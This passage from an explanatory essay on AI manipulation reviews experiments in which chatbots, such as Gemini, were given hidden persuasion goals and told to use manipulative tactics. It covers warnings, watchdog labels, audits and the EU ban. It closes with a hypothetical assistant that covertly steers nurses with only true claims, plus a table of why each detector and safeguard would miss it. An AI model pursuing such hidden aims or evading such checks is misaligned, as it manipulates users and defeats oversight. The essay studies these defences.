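Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the models were predicting lasting changes or temporary ones.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

Google DeepMind measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics on people and how often those tactics work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided imaginary money between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements.

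A third of the participants then read one-sided information on cards. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal. For half of these people, the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the rest, it had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or investing part of their bonus.

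| Subject | AI compared with the cards | Did instructions to manipulate help? |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed beliefs more | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed beliefs more, and more people invested their bonus | Only in strengthening views people already leaned towards |
| Health | With instructions to manipulate, the AI reversed more people's preferences; without them, it strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did | Yes |

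In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was not. Yet the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because they put people off or because the model used them on people who were already resisting. A developer who counts manipulative tactics may therefore learn little about how much a model influences people.

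None of the nine studies involved more than one conversation per person. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had several sessions but no directed persuasion. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind is exploring how to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Such tests would at least come closer to studying values.

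### Keeping a record and setting limits

Someone who doesn't trust their memory can write down their views in advance. If Ruth answered the same question every month, without looking at her old answers, the downward trend would be about 1.7 times its standard error after a year, which could still be chance. After two years it would be about 4.5 times, which is hard to dismiss as chance. The record would show that she had changed, but not whether the AI, her job or her children growing up was responsible. She might also approve of the change by then, so writing down her reasons as well as her ratings would help.

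A fixed limit, like Gandhi's five pills, doesn't require measurement. Ruth could decide now that she will never accept a job abroad without first discussing it with her husband for a month. Limits are easier to apply to decisions than to values, because it is clear whether someone has signed a contract but not whether they have come to care too little about their family. There is little evidence that either method works in conversations with AI.

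### Warnings

Researchers have tested warnings more thoroughly, with mixed results. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand told some people that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the change in political attitudes by about 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable further effect.

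The true benefit of the warning may be larger. The AI usually argued against people's starting positions, so some of the change in the unwarned group was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found no such protection when researchers warned 132 believers in conspiracy theories that a chatbot would try to change their minds. The chatbot remained effective, though the group was too small to rule out a modest reduction. But it lost much of its effect only when its instructions ruled out facts and reasoning, so people may discount one-sided opinions after a warning but still accept good evidence. Warnings had also failed to protect people from biased writing assistants.

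A warning during the conversation may work better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). After the third reply, about half began to see labels on manipulative messages and could open explanations of the tactic and the aim it served. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, while the others' moved 15.3 points.

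However, the labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which it had to write before each reply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. A company with a secret agenda would not publish its chatbot's plan, so the result shows what accurate labels could achieve rather than what a real product can do now.

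In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a separate system that reads the conversation and warns the user. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them.

| Type of help | Steered recommendations people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning when the system detected a tactic | 53.7% |
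| The same warning, with a required written response | 63.0% (not significantly different from no help) |

Briefing people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect. Overall, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative reply themselves. The warnings that worked did not make people significantly better at spotting manipulation, so people may be able to resist influence without recognising it.

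### Practice and second opinions

Inoculation goes further than a warning by having people practise refuting weak versions of an argument. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. Inoculation seems well suited to values, which many people have never had to defend. According to Smith and colleagues, a meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found effects of about *d* = 0.35 to 0.43 for inoculation and forewarning. It also found some protection against arguments that people had not practised refuting.

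If inoculation works, small steps could sometimes backfire. A persuader who starts with a weak argument may give the person the practice they need to reject a stronger one later. A careful persuader would avoid this by starting with points the person accepts and so has no reason to refute.

Friends and relatives can also help, because they may remember what someone used to say and haven't been through the same conversations. A second chatbot can check a claim without being influenced by the earlier discussion, but it may share the first one's biases, and it will have only the information the user gives it.

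### Limiting memory and hidden aims

A chatbot without memory of past conversations can't continue from where the last one ended unless the user tells it, but it could learn the user's current views by asking one or two questions. Removing memory would also make the chatbot less useful and might destroy the record that an auditor needs.

Restricting hidden aims addresses the problem more directly. Velez and colleagues argue that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same prompts repeatedly and checking whether its answers become more political. Their own chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. At that rate, an auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have about a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one mention. But one mention is weak evidence of covert persuasion, so the auditor would also need to know how often an ordinary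 chatbot brings up basic income.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. Under Article 5(1)(a), a practice is illegal only if all of these conditions apply:

- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
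- This leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that the EU ban on manipulative AI applies only when all of its conditions are met. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the company does not have to intend the manipulation, so the ban could cover a system that learned to manipulate people during training.

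Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether harm is significant depends partly on its cumulative effects, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. The Act's preamble also mentions harms that build up over time, in its discussion of people with particular vulnerabilities. Many small losses could therefore count together. But the ban concerns decisions and behaviour, so a slow change in values would probably fall outside it until the person acted on the new values. A regulator would also have to identify a manipulative technique, however much harm had accumulated.

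The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission adopted the guidelines, which are not binding, two days later, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that national authorities and the Commission began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament approved amendments that simplified the Act but kept its main provisions, according to its *AI Act* (2026).

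### What AI companies' own rules cover

Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks. According to King, the category covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The category sets a threshold for a model's abilities, and most everyday steering would fall far below it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have rules for individual conversations. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model should not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant viewpoints. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude limits the model to legitimate means of influence, such as evidence and sound arguments. It adds a test that fits incremental persuasion well. Claude may be manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it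 is influencing them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out.

Such rules don't guarantee how a model will behave when someone else writes its instructions. Velez and colleagues ran their covert campaign partly on Claude Sonnet 5, and Smith and colleagues' chatbot used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Both experiments had ethical review, but a dishonest operator could write similar instructions.

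### An honest assistant with a hidden goal

Suppose a recruitment agency offers nurses a free career assistant and secretly wants them to move abroad. Like Ruth's friend, the assistant makes one small, true point at a time over six months. Every test and defence could miss the plan:

| Test or defence | Why it could fail |
|---|---|
| Detector of manipulative text | Every message is accurate and polite |
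| Prediction of belief change | Each step is much smaller than the usual error |
| DeepMind's evaluation | It ends after one conversation |
| Warning | Ruth checks each claim and finds that it is true |
| Inoculation | She has practised refuting arguments for moving abroad, but the assistant starts with her pay |
| Second chatbot | She asks whether her hospital underpays her, and it does |
| Monthly record | It shows a change, but not the cause |
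| Fixed limit | Her priorities can change before she reaches the decision it covers |
| EU ban | A regulator would have to show that hiding the goal was deceptive, impaired her decision and was likely to cause significant harm |
| Company rules | The model's developer may not know about the agency's goal |

An auditor with access to the assistant's instructions could find the goal immediately. An auditor without them could simulate dozens of nurses with different priorities and have each one talk to the assistant for the equivalent of six months. An assistant that was helping them think would probably lead some to move and others to stay. If it steered nearly all of them abroad, including those with strong reasons to stay, the auditor would have good evidence of a hidden goal, even if every message was true.

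This method works best when the right answer differs from person to person. If a chatbot leads everyone to conclude that vaccines are safe, that may be because the evidence supports it. Simulated users may also be easier to persuade than real ones, so the audit could show which views the assistant was steering people toward, but not how many real users would adopt them.
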